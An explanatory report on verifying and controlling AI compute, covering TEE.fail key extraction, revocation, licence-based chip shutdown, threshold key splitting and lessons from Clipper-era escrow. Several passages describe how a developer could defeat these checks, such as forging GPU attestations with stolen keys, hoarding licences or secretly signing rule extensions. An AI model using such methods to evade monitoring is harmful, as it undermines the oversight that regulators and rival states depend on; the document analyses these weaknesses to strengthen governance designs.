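In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD said it planned no mitigations for TEE.fail because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. Intel said in *TEE.fail* (2025) that its earlier exclusion of such attacks still applied. AMD has nevertheless released fixes for a different problem that it also considered outside its threat model, according to its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*. But Chuang and colleagues write that Intel has indicated no microcode update can fix the weakness behind TEE.fail in current processors.

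ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency, distinguishes four kinds of attacker in its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025): another customer on the same machine, a malicious administrator, someone with physical access to the server, and the manufacturer or someone in its supply chain. Chip makers design confidential computing to protect against the first two, but ANSSI considers the protection against administrators too weak to stop a targeted, active attack.

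For most cloud customers, excluding physical attacks is a reasonable choice. The developer at Ritual describes Google's data centres as having armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of physical access control. An attacker would have to bring equipment past the guards, attach it to a live server and remove the results. Several people would probably know about the attack, and if the provider had organised it, any of them could expose the provider. The customer can also choose another provider, so Intel advises relying parties to understand how well the platforms they trust are physically protected.

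A's guards would keep out a thief, but they would also keep B from seeing what A's technicians do to the servers. A fits at least two of ANSSI's categories, the malicious administrator and the attacker with physical access. ANSSI advises users who fear their provider to move to one they trust or to run their own hardware in a controlled place. This does not help B, because B wants to check the computation in A's buildings.

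The low cost of TEE.fail also weakens Ansari's judgement that even a state could not afford to open and edit thousands of chips. Extracting keys may not require opening any chips. The developer at Ritual says TEE.fail takes about 15 minutes. If one extraction per server were enough, ten crews working around the clock could cover A's 25,000 servers in 26 days, less than the three months between B's inspections. Taking each server out of service and preparing it would add to that time, but a state could still plausibly do it.

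The attack matters for AI chips even though the keys belong to ordinary processors. Chuang and colleagues used a stolen processor key to present evidence from an Nvidia GPU in another computer as if it came from their own machine, and then ran AI workloads without any TEE protection. B would see a valid report from a genuine GPU, but that GPU would not be running the workloads.

### Recovering from a known leak

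The quickest remedy is **revocation**. Someone notices the leak and tells the manufacturer which device it came from. The manufacturer adds the device's certificate to a signed list, and verification services download the list and then reject anything signed with that key. Revocation fails if any of these steps fails. After the TEE.fail attack, the researchers put a bot online that produced fake attestations with a genuine Intel key. Intel updated its revocation lists in response, but a sample checking tool that came with the bot contained an old copy of the list and kept accepting the fakes.

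Revocation cannot recover secrets that someone has already released. If an auditor sent confidential test questions to what it thought was a protected environment, A still has them. Revocation also disadvantages an honest owner whose key was stolen, because the chip cannot attest until it has a new identity. It does not work against a leaked root key, because whoever holds that key can sign a competing revocation list. The manufacturer would have to create a new root, deliver it to every verifier through a separate channel, and issue new certificates to every chip it could still recognise as genuine.

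If faulty firmware exposed the key, the manufacturer can instead **bind the firmware's version number into the key**. AMD does this with a chain of hashes. Shen and Qin describe the calculation, which in simplified form is

s(v) = H^(255−v)(root)

where v is the firmware's security version, from 0 to 255, H is a one-way hash function, and the exponent is the number of times the chip applies it to the root secret. Firmware at version 10 receives a value that the chip has hashed 245 times, and firmware at version 11 receives one that it has hashed 244 times. Hashing the second value once more gives the first, but nobody can work backwards. A thief who steals the secret for version 10 can therefore imitate version 10 and everything older, but not version 11.

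Recovery then requires the manufacturer to fix the firmware and raise its version number, the owner to install the update, and B to reject reports from older versions. This works only if the root secret is still safe and the fault is in software. Shen and Qin found a leak of the root secret itself, which lets an attacker compute the key for any version AMD ever releases for that chip. TEE.fail extracted keys from machines that already had the latest updates, so B had no newer version to require.

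Shen and Qin suggest that AMD could also mix the contents of the firmware into the calculation, as Nvidia's GPUs do, so that altered firmware would produce the wrong key. AMD would then lose some flexibility, including the ability to release several firmware builds under one version number.

Intel calls its version of this process TCB Recovery, after the trusted computing base, the set of components on which security depends. Intel's *Platform Security Guidance* explains that all the relevant parties have to install the updates before attestation can reflect them. That takes time, so Intel lets verifiers choose between "early" checking data and "standard" data, which arrives 12 months later. A verifier on the standard setting could keep accepting vulnerable firmware for a year. One of A's sites could reach the agreed limit in about 290 days, so B would need the early setting, even though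 some machines that A was using honestly would fail attestation until A updated them.

**Re-provisioning** gives a chip a new secret and a new certificate. According to the developer at Ritual, a factory reset on an Intel server creates a new platform identity, and any endorsement of the old identity no longer applies to the machine. The old key does not stop working by itself, so the manufacturer should also revoke its certificate. Someone must also make sure nobody extracts the new secret, because if A resets its own servers in its own building, it can extract the new keys the next day.

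Someone could extract a key from a second-hand processor months or years before its installation and use it later, as Elod pointed out on Intel's support forum in *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform after leaked private PCK*. Elod asked Intel which recovery procedures it supported, how long they took, and whether combining them with a physical audit and a locked enclosure would be enough. The post had received no reply by November 2025. It seems sensible to do the reset in front of an inspector and then seal the server, but B would then depend on the seal.

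The last option is to **replace the hardware**. This can fix flaws in permanent circuits or read-only memory if a sound replacement exists and someone destroys or reliably revokes the old chips. To address TEE.fail, A could keep its 200,000 accelerators and replace only the processors in its 25,000 servers. But Intel named processors from the fourth generation of its Xeon server line through Xeon 6 as affected, so A would have to buy other processors or wait for a new design.

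### Leaks that nobody notices

All of these remedies depend on someone discovering the leak, and copying a key may leave no trace. A duplicated identity would expose a careless thief, but if A copied its own servers' keys and used each one only to lie about the server it came from, no identity would be duplicated.

B could require new keys every month, even if no one suspected a leak. This would work quite well against an outside thief, who would have to break in again each month. But A is already inside, and unless something stops its staff from reaching the hardware unseen, they can copy every new key as easily as the old one, and B will have no reason to revoke any of them.

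### TEE Anchor: endorsing the chip's keeper

TEE.fail led to several proposals that would limit which machines a verifier accepts. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, September 2026) proposed that a machine should need endorsements from both its manufacturer and the organisation running it. The proposal is aimed at an attacker who owns a server, extracts its key at home and then pretends that the server is in a well-guarded data centre, which ordinary attestation cannot detect.

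To register its machines, the organisation first reads each processor's permanent identifier from evidence signed by the manufacturer, then puts it in a certificate signed with the organisation's own key. It uses the identifier rather than the attestation key because attestation keys change with firmware updates. When a report arrives, the verifier runs the usual checks, then compares the identifier in the report with the one in the organisation's certificate. A report forged with a stolen key still carries the identifier of the processor the key came from, so a report from an attacker's home server will not match. If a machine is sold or compromised, the organisation can revoke its certificate without waiting for the manufacturer.

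In Sakurai's tests, the extra check took only about 5 milliseconds, and registering a machine took about 6 or 7. The design covers Intel, AMD and Arm processors, although Sakurai tested the Arm version on an emulator because no suitable hardware was available.

The new assumption is that the organisation buys its machines from a safe source and keeps attackers away from them. Sakurai states this and excludes attackers who can physically reach those machines. The change is an improvement for a bank that trusts its cloud provider's guards, because a key stolen elsewhere no longer works. If A signs the certificates for its own data centres, B learns only that A claims the chips as its own. The signed list would still prevent A from using keys taken from unlisted processors, but not from extracting the keys of listed ones. B could also compare the list with what inspectors find.

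An endorsement can also become outdated, because the certificate shows only that the organisation once registered a processor, not that it still has it. TEE Anchor relies on the organisation to revoke the certificate and on the verifier to run an optional revocation check. Intel has a similar scheme, only for its own processors, in which owners sign statements that particular machines belong to them. A draft standard for that scheme, *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026), recommends short validity periods and suggests renewing the statements whenever Intel carries out a TCB Recovery. But Intel's software makes them valid for five years by default, and the draft sets no maximum.

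B would do better with an endorser independent of A. The Proof of Cloud Alliance keeps a shared register of processors and their locations. Several independent organisations manage it, and adding a machine requires a majority vote and measures such as having members witness it in person. Sakurai counts this effort as a disadvantage, which is fair for a company that only wants to vouch for its own servers. For A and B, the effort could be worthwhile because neither would have to trust the other about where a processor was on the day it was registered. B would still need a way to tell whether anyone had opened the server since then.

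## Who should control the signing keys, and what does splitting them achieve?

If A extracts a key from one server, A can lie about the eight GPUs in that server. Companies and governments hold the keys that could affect all 200,000 of A's chips, and they can misuse those keys without any laboratory work. A full compute-governance scheme would need at least five kinds of key.

| Key | Usual or proposed holder | Purpose | Possible abuse |
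|---|---|---|---|
| Device identity | The chip, with a certificate from its manufacturer | Shows which chip an attestation came from | Anyone with a copy can impersonate the chip |
| Firmware signing | The manufacturer | Approves the software that starts the chip | Install firmware that lies to B, copies A's models or ignores the rules |
| Rule updates | Several states | Changes what the chips may compute | Relax the rules for a friend, or slow down a rival's chips |
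| Operating licences | A regulator or several states | Lets a chip keep working for a limited time | Stop someone's chips, or license forbidden ones |
| Log encryption | Escrow holders | Opens the records of training runs | Read A's secrets, or keep evidence from B |

Some of these keys can override others, as licensing shows.

### What an operating licence depends on

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes a version of offline licensing, in which an AI chip stops working unless its owner keeps supplying it with licences from a regulator. Each licence is a small signed file containing the chip's identity number, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles. The chip checks that the identity number is its own, that the licence number is higher than any it has used, and that the signature matches the regulator's public key. It then counts down the allowance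 as it works and halts at zero. Petrie's example licence allows 10^15 cycles, which would last about a week at 1.7 billion cycles a second.

The regulator's public key is part of the chip's firmware, and only the manufacturer's signature protects it from alteration. The manufacturer could therefore sign new firmware that contains a different public key or leaves out the licence check. Anyone who stole the manufacturer's signing key could do the same. Petrie notes that an attacker might instead get an employee to add a backdoor.

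Petrie thinks chip makers should probably not decide who gets a licence, because they have a conflict of interest. But in this design the chip maker can overrule the regulator. Dividing the regulator's key among five governments would achieve little if one company could still sign firmware by itself.

### A licence key from generation to destruction

The regulator first generates a private key, which it keeps, and a matching public key, which goes into the chips. If one official does this on one computer, everyone has to trust that neither kept an extra copy of the private key. Witnesses can help, as they do in the setup ceremonies for some proof systems, but they may not notice a copy being sent over a hidden connection.

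The regulator then has to store the private key. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) recommends hardware security modules, devices that use a key without revealing it, along with strict physical access controls and encrypted backups in several places. The backups are essential because if an attacker destroyed every copy of the key, nobody could issue another licence and the chips would stop for good, but each backup also gives a thief another target. The modules may be less secure than they sound, since one hardware expert told Baker and colleagues that security researchers had broken the guarantees of every module they had got hold of.

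How the regulator can protect the signing key depends on how often the key has to be used. Under Petrie's 2024 design, A's 200,000 chips would together need a new licence about every three seconds. The 2025 design puts thousands of small security blocks in each chip, and each block needs its own licence. This makes the lock much harder to remove, because an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. In one calculation, Petrie assumes 1,000 blocks per chip and two licences per block per day. A's chips would then need 400 million licences a day, or about 4,600 a second.

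No official could review each of these requests, so the regulator's computers would have to sign them automatically. The people who administer those computers would then have as much power as the official formally in charge of the key. Rule updates might happen only a few times a year, so the key holders would have time to meet, read each update and sign it by hand.

If a licence key leaks, the regulator needs to replace it. In the 2024 design, a firmware update can give the chips a new public key, provided the manufacturer signs the update and A installs it. In the 2025 design, the public key is part of the chip's circuitry, so neither A nor the regulator can replace it. The chip also contains no secret for A to extract. Petrie suggests using different keys for different batches of chips, so that a leak affects only one batch.

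Finally, the regulator should destroy an old private key once no chip needs it. Nobody can prove they have destroyed every copy, so it is safer to make sure the chips no longer accept the old key.

### Splitting a key with Shamir's method

At each of these stages, one dishonest official could do great damage. A threshold scheme reduces this danger by dividing the key. Adi Shamir published the standard method in 1979.

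It relies on the fact that three points determine a parabola, while two points leave infinitely many possibilities. To divide a key among five holders so that any three can recover it, a dealer chooses a random parabola whose value at zero is the key. Each holder receives the value at one other point. The arithmetic uses remainders after division by a prime number, which is 17 in this example and about 78 digits long in practice. Suppose the key is 7 and the dealer picks

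f(x) = 7 + 3x + 5x² (mod 17)

The five holders receive f(1) = 15, f(2) = 16, f(3) = 10, f(4) = 14 and f(5) = 11. The first three can recover the key with a fixed formula:

key = 3f(1) − 3f(2) + f(3) = 45 − 48 + 10 = 7

The first two holders alone can work out only that the key is f(3) − 3. Since f(3) is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 16, the key is too, so they learn nothing about it from their two shares.

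The method exposes the whole key at two points. The dealer knows the key and could keep a copy. Later, when three holders combine their shares, whoever does the calculation also learns the key and can use it again without them. If the holders rebuilt A's log key to settle a dispute about site 7, they would also expose the logs of the other 19 sites.

### Using a key that nobody has ever seen

Threshold signing removes the second weakness. Each holder applies its own share to the message and releases only the result. Anyone can then combine three of these results into a signature.

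Suppose the number 4 represents the message and a signature is the key times the message. The correct signature is 7 × 4 = 28, which leaves a remainder of 11 after division by 17. The first three holders multiply their shares by 4 and get 9, 13 and 6. The formula then gives 3 × 9 − 3 × 13 + 6 = −6, which also leaves a remainder of 11 after division by 17. The holders have produced the signature without anyone calculating the key, 7. In this toy version, anyone could divide the signature by 4 to find the key. Real schemes use a mathematical structure in which nobody knows a practical way to reverse the multiplication. A similar technique lets holders decrypt one site's log without rebuilding the key that opens the rest.

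Distributed key generation removes the need for a dealer. Each of the five holders picks a secret number and divides it among all five with Shamir's method. If they pick 2, 5, 1, 9 and 7, the key is their sum, 24, which again leaves 7 when divided by 17. Nobody calculates this sum. Each holder adds up the five values it has received, and the total is its share of the key, because adding parabolas produces another parabola. Each holder also publishes commitments to its parabola, which fix the numbers without revealing them, so the others can check that the values they receive are consistent.

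The holders can also replace their shares without changing the key, by using the same procedure to share out a zero and adding the new values to their old ones. Chips with a permanent public key therefore need no update. A thief who stole two shares last year and one this year could not combine them. But the holders must delete their old shares, and nobody can check that they have.

A simpler way to require several approvals is to give each party its own key. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes this for flexHEGs, security processors that would monitor AI chips and enforce rules on them. The processor hashes a proposed update, ignores signatures from unknown or repeated signers, and installs the update once it has counted k valid signatures from the n authorised parties.

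With separate signatures, everyone can see who approved an update, but each device has to store n public keys and needs an update when a party changes its key. Threshold signing lets the device store one public key and check one signature, which would suit Petrie's tiny security blocks, but the signature usually doesn't reveal which holders took part. States would probably want to know who signed a rule update, and a flexHEG processor should have room for the extra keys.

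### How much safer is a 3-of-5 scheme?

Suppose each of the five holders has a 5 per cent chance of being compromised, through theft, bribery or a dishonest employee, and that these chances are independent. The probability that at least three are compromised is

10(0.05)³(0.95)² + 5(0.05)⁴(0.95) + (0.05)⁵ ≈ 0.00116

or about 0.12 per cent. With a single holder it would be 5 per cent, so splitting the key makes misuse about 43 times less likely.

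This improvement depends on the holders being independent. Suppose three of them are agencies of the same government, and there is a 5 per cent chance that it will order them to misuse the key. The other two holders can neither reach the threshold themselves nor stop the three from reaching it, so the risk is back to 5 per cent. If the three agencies belong to A and the key can license A's forbidden training run, 5 per cent is probably far too low an estimate. If only two holders answer to one government, and either both misuse the key or neither does, the risk is about 0.7 per cent, six times the figure for independent holders.

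Shared equipment can have the same effect. If all five holders use the same model of hardware security module, and that model has a 1 per cent chance of a flaw that exposes every key stored in it, the total risk rises to about 1.1 per cent, however honest the holders are.

Any three holders can also block a signature by refusing to take part. If each holder has an independent 5 per cent chance of refusing, the probability of a blockage is also 0.12 per cent. A government that controls three holders can block signatures as well as produce them, so if there is a 5 per cent chance that it orders a refusal, the chance of a blockage is again 5 per cent. Other thresholds reduce one danger but increase the other.

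| Signatures needed | Chance that enough holders are compromised to misuse the key | Chance that enough holders refuse to block its use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 22.6% | 0.00003% |
| 2 of 5 | 2.3% | 0.003% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.003% | 2.3% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 22.6% |

The refusal figures are especially optimistic when the key holders are states, because a diplomatic crisis can make several governments refuse in the same week, whereas a thief has to break into each holder separately. Even if the governments decided independently, a 30 per cent chance of each refusing would give a 16 per cent chance of a blockage.

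### Who could shut down A's computers?

When a chip needs regular licences, anyone who can block a licence can stop the chip. If B alone licensed A's chips, it could shut down all 20 sites within about a week by not issuing new licences. If every licence needed signatures from both A and B, either could stop the chips. If a signature from either were enough, A could license its own chips and B could not stop them.

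Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that chips accept a licence from any one of several major states, so that shutting down anyone's chips would require all of those states to agree. This would protect a company or a smaller country from one hostile government. It would be a poor way to enforce limits on those states themselves, because each could issue its own licences.

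*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) argues that being able to enforce rules through licences would build confidence that others were complying, which would encourage states to cooperate. If state B held the licence key, it would probably agree, but state A would have to run its economy, and perhaps its military, on computers that its rival could turn off.

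The power to stop the chips also has practical limits. A could save licences and use them after B stopped issuing more. To counter this, Petrie's 2024 design has the regulator ask for attestations that a chip has used its earlier licences, but A could forge these if it had extracted the attestation key. Shorter licences would let B act sooner but would make an accidental interruption more damaging. The 2025 design therefore proposes licences that last for days, which leaves time to restore a broken connection or bring in licences on storage devices.

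Baker and colleagues describe a compromise in which a small, known set of A's own chips would issue the licences, and B, the verifier, would monitor all communication with them. B would learn how many chips A was licensing, including any at undeclared sites, but could not block the licences. A could keep backups of the issuing chips in secure places in case of sabotage. This seems a more realistic bargain between rivals, although B would still depend on the licence check inside every chip.

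None of these designs is ready to use against a state. Petrie thought in 2024 that the firmware version could be ready within a year, but acknowledged that physical attacks could defeat it. Ansari says both the security blocks and the flexHEG processor need further research, and cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for wide enough deployment. Ansari also points out that the blocks are physically exposed across the chip, while a single processor in a protective enclosure is easier to defend but gives an attacker only one thing to defeat.

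### When several states sign the rules

Rule updates give states a less obvious way to shut down each other's computers. Suppose flexHEG processors accept new rules only when every participating state has signed them, so any state can veto a change. If the old rules stay in force indefinitely, a veto does little immediate harm because everyone's chips keep running, but a state could avoid a stricter rule by never installing it. Aarne and Petrie would therefore make each update expire after a period such as three months, at which point the chip locks unless a newer update has been installed. A state could then shut down everyone's chips by vetoing the next update.

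Expiry lets a state with a veto shut chips down by refusing to sign the next update. It could withhold its signature until the others gave in to its demands. The most dangerous case Aarne and Petrie describe is a state that has secretly found a way around the restrictions on its own chips. If it refused to sign, its rivals' chips would stop while its own kept working.

The proposed solution is to let a majority extend the current rules. One state could still block a new rule, but it could no longer stop the chips. With only three states, two could still threaten the third by refusing an extension. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* also describes enforcing updates by having each licence specify the oldest version of the rules a chip may run.

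| Arrangement | Who can veto a licence or update? | Who can stop A's chips by refusing to sign? |
|---|---|---|
| B licenses A's chips | B | B |
| A and B must both sign each licence | Either | Either |
| A or B can sign a licence | Only both together | Only both together |
| All states sign updates, which never expire | Any state | Nobody |
| All states sign updates, which expire | Any state | Any state |
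| All states sign updates, which expire unless a majority extends them | Any state | Half the states or more |

Making extensions easy creates another opportunity to cheat. If one signature were enough to extend the old rules, A could publicly approve a stricter update, then secretly sign an extension for some of its own data centres. The chips there could not detect that newer rules existed. Aarne and Petrie suggest keeping each state's signing key in a device that numbers everything it signs and will not sign two conflicting versions. A state can easily prove that it signed something by producing the signature, but according to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, proving that it did not would probably require evidence from every device that contains its key.

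States could instead decide by vote, with k of n votes needed to change the rules. A single state has a veto only if it controls at least n − k + 1 votes. Aarne and Petrie give the number as n − k, which is one too few, since in a 3-of-5 vote a state with two votes loses to the other three. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on a veto, because without one the others could pass a rule that slowed down a type of chip used mainly by one country. An update can also change the list of signers and the number of votes required, so a coalition that won a single ballot could exclude everyone else from the next. The parties could reduce this risk by requiring unanimity to change the voting system, while still allowing a smaller majority to make routine adjustments.

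A fallback that always permitted small computations would make a deadlock less harmful. Aarne and Petrie think this would be very difficult to build into early versions. Any flaw in a permanent fallback could be fixed only if the chips' owners agreed.

### Moving approval from the chip maker to the verifier

All these voting arrangements are useless if a manufacturer that one side distrusts can still install any firmware it likes. Baker and colleagues suggest that it may be feasible to revoke the manufacturer's authority to approve firmware and give it to a chosen verifier. For example, if A controlled the company that made its chips, B could insist that the chips accept only firmware B had approved.

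The chip would first have to stop accepting the manufacturer's signing key and start accepting B's, with no way to reverse the change. Baker and colleagues note that key revocation is a common feature of cryptographic systems. But the transfer would probably require new hardware if the chip's earliest start-up code permanently trusts the manufacturer's key.

A must also be unable to turn off secure boot or interfere with it unnoticed. Hardware often includes an option to disable secure boot. A firmware update could remove that option, but past attempts have contained flaws that attackers exploited. Unless the chip can fully resist tampering, B would need to inspect a random sample of chips.

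The chip also needs an attestation key that A cannot read or overwrite without leaving evidence. Since the manufacturer may have a copy of the original key, the chip would need a new one from a source B trusts. B would also need reference values that did not come from the manufacturer. Baker and colleagues suggest that A and B could create these values together by simulating a correct start-up in an environment that protects both sides' secrets.

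Even then, the manufacturer might have hidden a backdoor in the circuits, and changing the keys would not remove it. Baker and colleagues propose that the verifier examine the design for backdoors, then take apart a random sample of chips layer by layer to check that they match the design.

A would object too, because B could now approve firmware that stole A's models or disabled A's chips. Requiring signatures from both A and B would prevent either from installing firmware alone, but it would also let either block an urgent security fix.

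## What would key escrow add, and what do earlier escrow schemes show?

The signing keys discussed so far belong to chip makers, regulators or groups of states. Escrow usually involves a key belonging to the party under inspection, such as the key to A's encrypted logs. If outside parties hold that key, B could find out what happened at a site even after A stopped cooperating.

This works only if A doesn't have the sole copy of the encrypted data. Otherwise, A can delete it and the key holders will have nothing to decrypt. A scheme meant to work without A's help therefore needs an archive of the encrypted data that A cannot access.

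### What A could put in escrow

The most useful keys to escrow are those to workload logs, because inspectors could use them to check a training run months later. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) suggests that AI chips could help developers log their workloads securely and later present the logs to inspectors themselves. Giving outside holders the key is a logical extension of that proposal, but it adds a risk, since detailed logs can reveal a company's methods. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) considers it undesirable for compute providers to have direct access to their customers' code and data. Dishonest escrow holders could gain much the same access by decrypting a copy of the logs in private, probably without being detected.

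A could also deposit the key to a model's stored weights, the numbers that training produces. If A had already trained a model above the agreed limit, it could offer to lock the model away instead of deleting it. The holders could return the key if the agreement ended or the model passed a safety test. This is only a logical possibility, since none of the AI designs described so far works this way. Its main weakness is that A may have kept another copy. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) points out that people can copy a trained model's weights undetectably. Escrow could therefore give B access to the model without ensuring that A had lost it.

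Researchers have clearly proposed only one type of key, the type that halts or unlocks chips, in Petrie's licences and in the rule updates that several states would sign. These keys count as escrow only loosely, because A never owned them. Baker and colleagues urge caution with verification tools that can also enforce rules, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement.

| Key | What holders could make possible | Possible abuse | Would anyone notice? | Status for AI |
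|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workload logs | B checks a past training run without A's help | Holders read A's secrets or keep evidence from B | Secret reading, probably not; a refusal, yes | Logical extension of logging proposals |
| Stored weights | Holders release a locked model under agreed conditions | Holders steal or withhold the model; A keeps another copy | Theft or a second copy, probably not; a refusal, yes | Logical possibility |
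| Halting or unlocking chips | Holders stop chips or let them run | Holders shut down a rival or license forbidden work | A shutdown, yes; a secret licence, probably not | Proposed |

### How the Clipper chip divided a key

In April 1993 the US government announced a plan for escrow on a much larger scale. Officials feared that cheap encryption would make wiretaps useless. They offered a chip called Clipper that encrypted telephone calls strongly but let the government decrypt them when it had legal authority. According to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), this initiative brought the word "escrow" into cryptography. In ordinary business, an escrow agent is a disinterested outsider who follows rules the parties can see and is legally liable for breaking them.

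Denning and Smid, in *Key Escrowing Today*, describe the system from close range, since Denning was one of its outside reviewers and Smid managed the escrow programme. Each chip had its own device key, 80 bits long. The government split the key into two components with an operation called XOR, which compares two strings of bits and writes 1 wherever they differ. A four-bit version looks like this:

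0110 XOR 1101 = 1011

Here the key is 1011. As with Shamir's shares, one component alone reveals nothing about the key. This is a threshold scheme with two holders, both of whom are needed to recover the key.

On 4 February 1994, Attorney General Janet Reno announced that the two holders would be the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Department of Commerce, and the Automated Systems Division of the Treasury (Department of Justice, 1994).

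For each call, the two telephones agreed on a new session key to encrypt it. The chip then sent a 128-bit field with the call, containing the chip's identity number, a checksum, and the session key encrypted with the device key. A second layer of encryption covered the whole field, using a "family key" common to all the chips. The police could remove this outer layer with the family key and read the identity number. They then needed both components of that chip's device key to recover the session key and listen to the call.

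Officers from both agencies attended when the chips received their keys. A workstation in a secure room generated each device key, split it, and passed the whole key to a machine that could program about 120 chips an hour. The officers carried the encrypted components back on floppy disks in tamper-evident packages and locked them in safes that took two people to open. The workstation still handled every complete key, which made it a single point of trust, like the dealer in Shamir's method. The officers relied on a program to erase the workstation's memory.

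To obtain a device key, an agency had to send both holders a written request that identified the chip and the investigators, stated the legal basis and duration of the wiretap, and certified that the wiretap was lawful. A government attorney also had to confirm that it was lawful. The National Research Council writes that police would present court orders to the holders, but the Department of Justice, which published the procedures, describes only the certification and the attorney's confirmation. If the Department's account is right, the holders had to trust the attorney because they could not judge for themselves whether a wiretap was legal.

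Releasing a key also gave investigators more access than they needed. A Clipper chip's device key never changed, so anyone who kept a copy could decrypt that telephone's calls after the wiretap expired. The rules required the police to erase the key and confirm this to the key holders. Department of Justice staff would audit the records, but Denning and Smid acknowledged that audits could reveal misuse only after it had happened. The two key holders, the federal investigators and the auditors all worked for the US executive branch, so an order from its head could have compromised all of them.

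### Why few people wanted it

NIST's *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publication 185, Escrowed Encryption Standard (EES)* (1994) summarises 298 comments on the standard from individuals and industry organisations, nearly all of them negative. The comments were not a random sample, because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had collected 225 of them. Fifteen industry organisations and 193 individuals objected to the secrecy of the encryption algorithm, and some commenters said that a government could not act as an independent escrow agent.

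NIST said the algorithm had to stay secret because otherwise people could build devices that used it without the escrow feature. A few outside cryptographers with security clearances examined it and reported no significant weakness, but their time and resources were limited, and everyone else had to trust their findings. Denning and Smid also discuss a flaw that the cryptographer Matt Blaze found in the escrow protocol in 1994. They considered it impractical to exploit in live telephone calls.

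Nobody outside the government had to use Clipper, and people who wanted to hide their calls from the police could choose other encryption. According to the National Research Council, AT&T had sold 10,000 to 15,000 of its telephone encryption devices by early 1996, and only some of those contained the chip. Crypto Museum describes AT&T's device as the only product to use Clipper before the chip was withdrawn. NIST had expected the escrow system to cost about $14 million to set up and $16 million a year to run. Even if all 15,000 devices had contained the chip, the running cost would have been more than $1,000 per device per year.

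Tech Monitor reported that the National Research Council's committee opposed aggressive promotion of escrow but thought some pilot projects were worthwhile. *A New Approach to Software Key Escrow* argued that people outside government would be most likely to accept escrow if legislation specified when holders could release keys and the penalties for abuse.

Clipper is therefore good evidence about adoption, but rather poor evidence about how key holders behave. When Denning and Smid wrote in September 1994, the holders had not released any operational key components. The system failed commercially before anyone could learn how the holders would act under pressure.

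### The security case against escrow

The US government kept looking for other forms of escrow after Clipper. *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 1997) examined the requirements common to all these schemes rather than the details of individual ones. Law enforcement wanted access to both live communications and stored files, without the user's knowledge, at any hour and within about two hours of a request. It wanted this access in products used worldwide.

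Those requirements cause most of the problems. Someone has to keep a key secret for years while being ready to use it at short notice. An insider can abuse the access, and a thief who breaks into the key store gains far more than one who breaks into a single user's computer. Abelson and colleagues argue that splitting keys among several holders does not remove the difficulty, because the holders still need staff and equipment that can respond quickly and secretly, and an attacker can target the procedure for requesting keys instead of the keys.

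Escrow also conflicts with forward secrecy, the practice of discarding a conversation's key once the conversation ends so that a later theft cannot expose what was said. An escrow system has to keep some way of recovering that key.

All eleven authors returned to the subject with four colleagues in *Keys Under Doormats* (2015), after American and British officials had again asked for access to encrypted data. By then forward secrecy was much more common, so mandatory access would have meant undoing an improvement that companies had already made. The paper also argued that added complexity creates vulnerabilities, especially in a feature that police use in secret and outsiders can't easily test. It cited the US Office of Personnel Management, where hackers had stolen the records of millions of government employees, as an example of a concentrated target. Its authors also asked who would control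 access when a product crosses borders, since any government could demand American companies' keys.

### Do these objections apply to data centres?

Several of them become much weaker when the depositors are a few hundred data centres. B doesn't need to read A's logs secretly, so the agreement could require the holders to notify A of every request and wait a week before acting, which would give A time to object. The holders could then keep their shares offline, in safes, because nobody would expect an answer within two hours.

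The number of keys would also be manageable. If each of A's 20 sites used a new key every month, the holders would receive 240 a year. Three hundred data centres would produce 3,600 a year, which is few compared with Clipper, where a programming room could program that many chips in 30 hours.

Logs are also the kind of data for which key recovery makes the most sense. Abelson and colleagues accept that companies may want to recover keys to stored files they cannot reproduce, whereas two people whose call fails can agree on a new key. Forward secrecy matters less for logs because they are kept to be read later. Old logs could still expose methods that A continues to use, so the holders should destroy each key once the agreed inspection period ends.

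Other objections remain, and the risk of an attack on the key holders is greater. A telephone user's key might expose a few conversations, but a frontier laboratory's logs could be worth billions to a competitor, and intelligence agencies would have strong reasons to attack the holders. Jurisdiction is also a harder problem, because A and B have no common court that could issue a warrant. They would have to agree in advance on who could authorise an opening, and then trust that body.

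A can still avoid the system, as Clipper's critics expected criminals to do. It could train at an undeclared site or feed false records into the logs. An agreement can make escrow compulsory at declared sites, which solves Clipper's problem of voluntary use, but it cannot ensure that the deposited records are true.

Abelson and colleagues also distinguish between keys that protect secrets and keys that sign statements, and see no legitimate reason to recover signing keys. The same reasoning applies to AI chips. If an escrow holder had a copy of a chip's attestation key, the holder could forge evidence against A, and A could dismiss genuine evidence as a forgery. A lost signing key should be replaced, because keeping a second copy would only create doubt about who signed what.

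The choice of holders matters as much as their number. *Descriptions of Key Escrow Systems* includes a commercial scheme from Bankers Trust in which a corporation chose its own escrow agents. That suits a company worried about losing its files, but B would hardly trust five holders that A had picked. If A and B each chose two holders and agreed on the fifth, with a threshold of three, A could not block an opening alone, nor could B order one. But the fifth holder would decide every dispute and so be the obvious person to bribe.

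The best case for escrow is therefore quite narrow. Escrow would cover encrypted logs in an archive outside A's control, A would know whenever they were opened, and B would use them when it urgently needed evidence that A refused to provide. For example, if A suddenly withdrew from the agreement, B would want to know how far A's latest training run had gone.

### Proving that the deposit is the right key

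The holders might not discover until that crisis that A had given them random numbers. Verifiable secret sharing addresses this by letting each holder check its share on arrival. Paul Feldman published a practical version in 1987.

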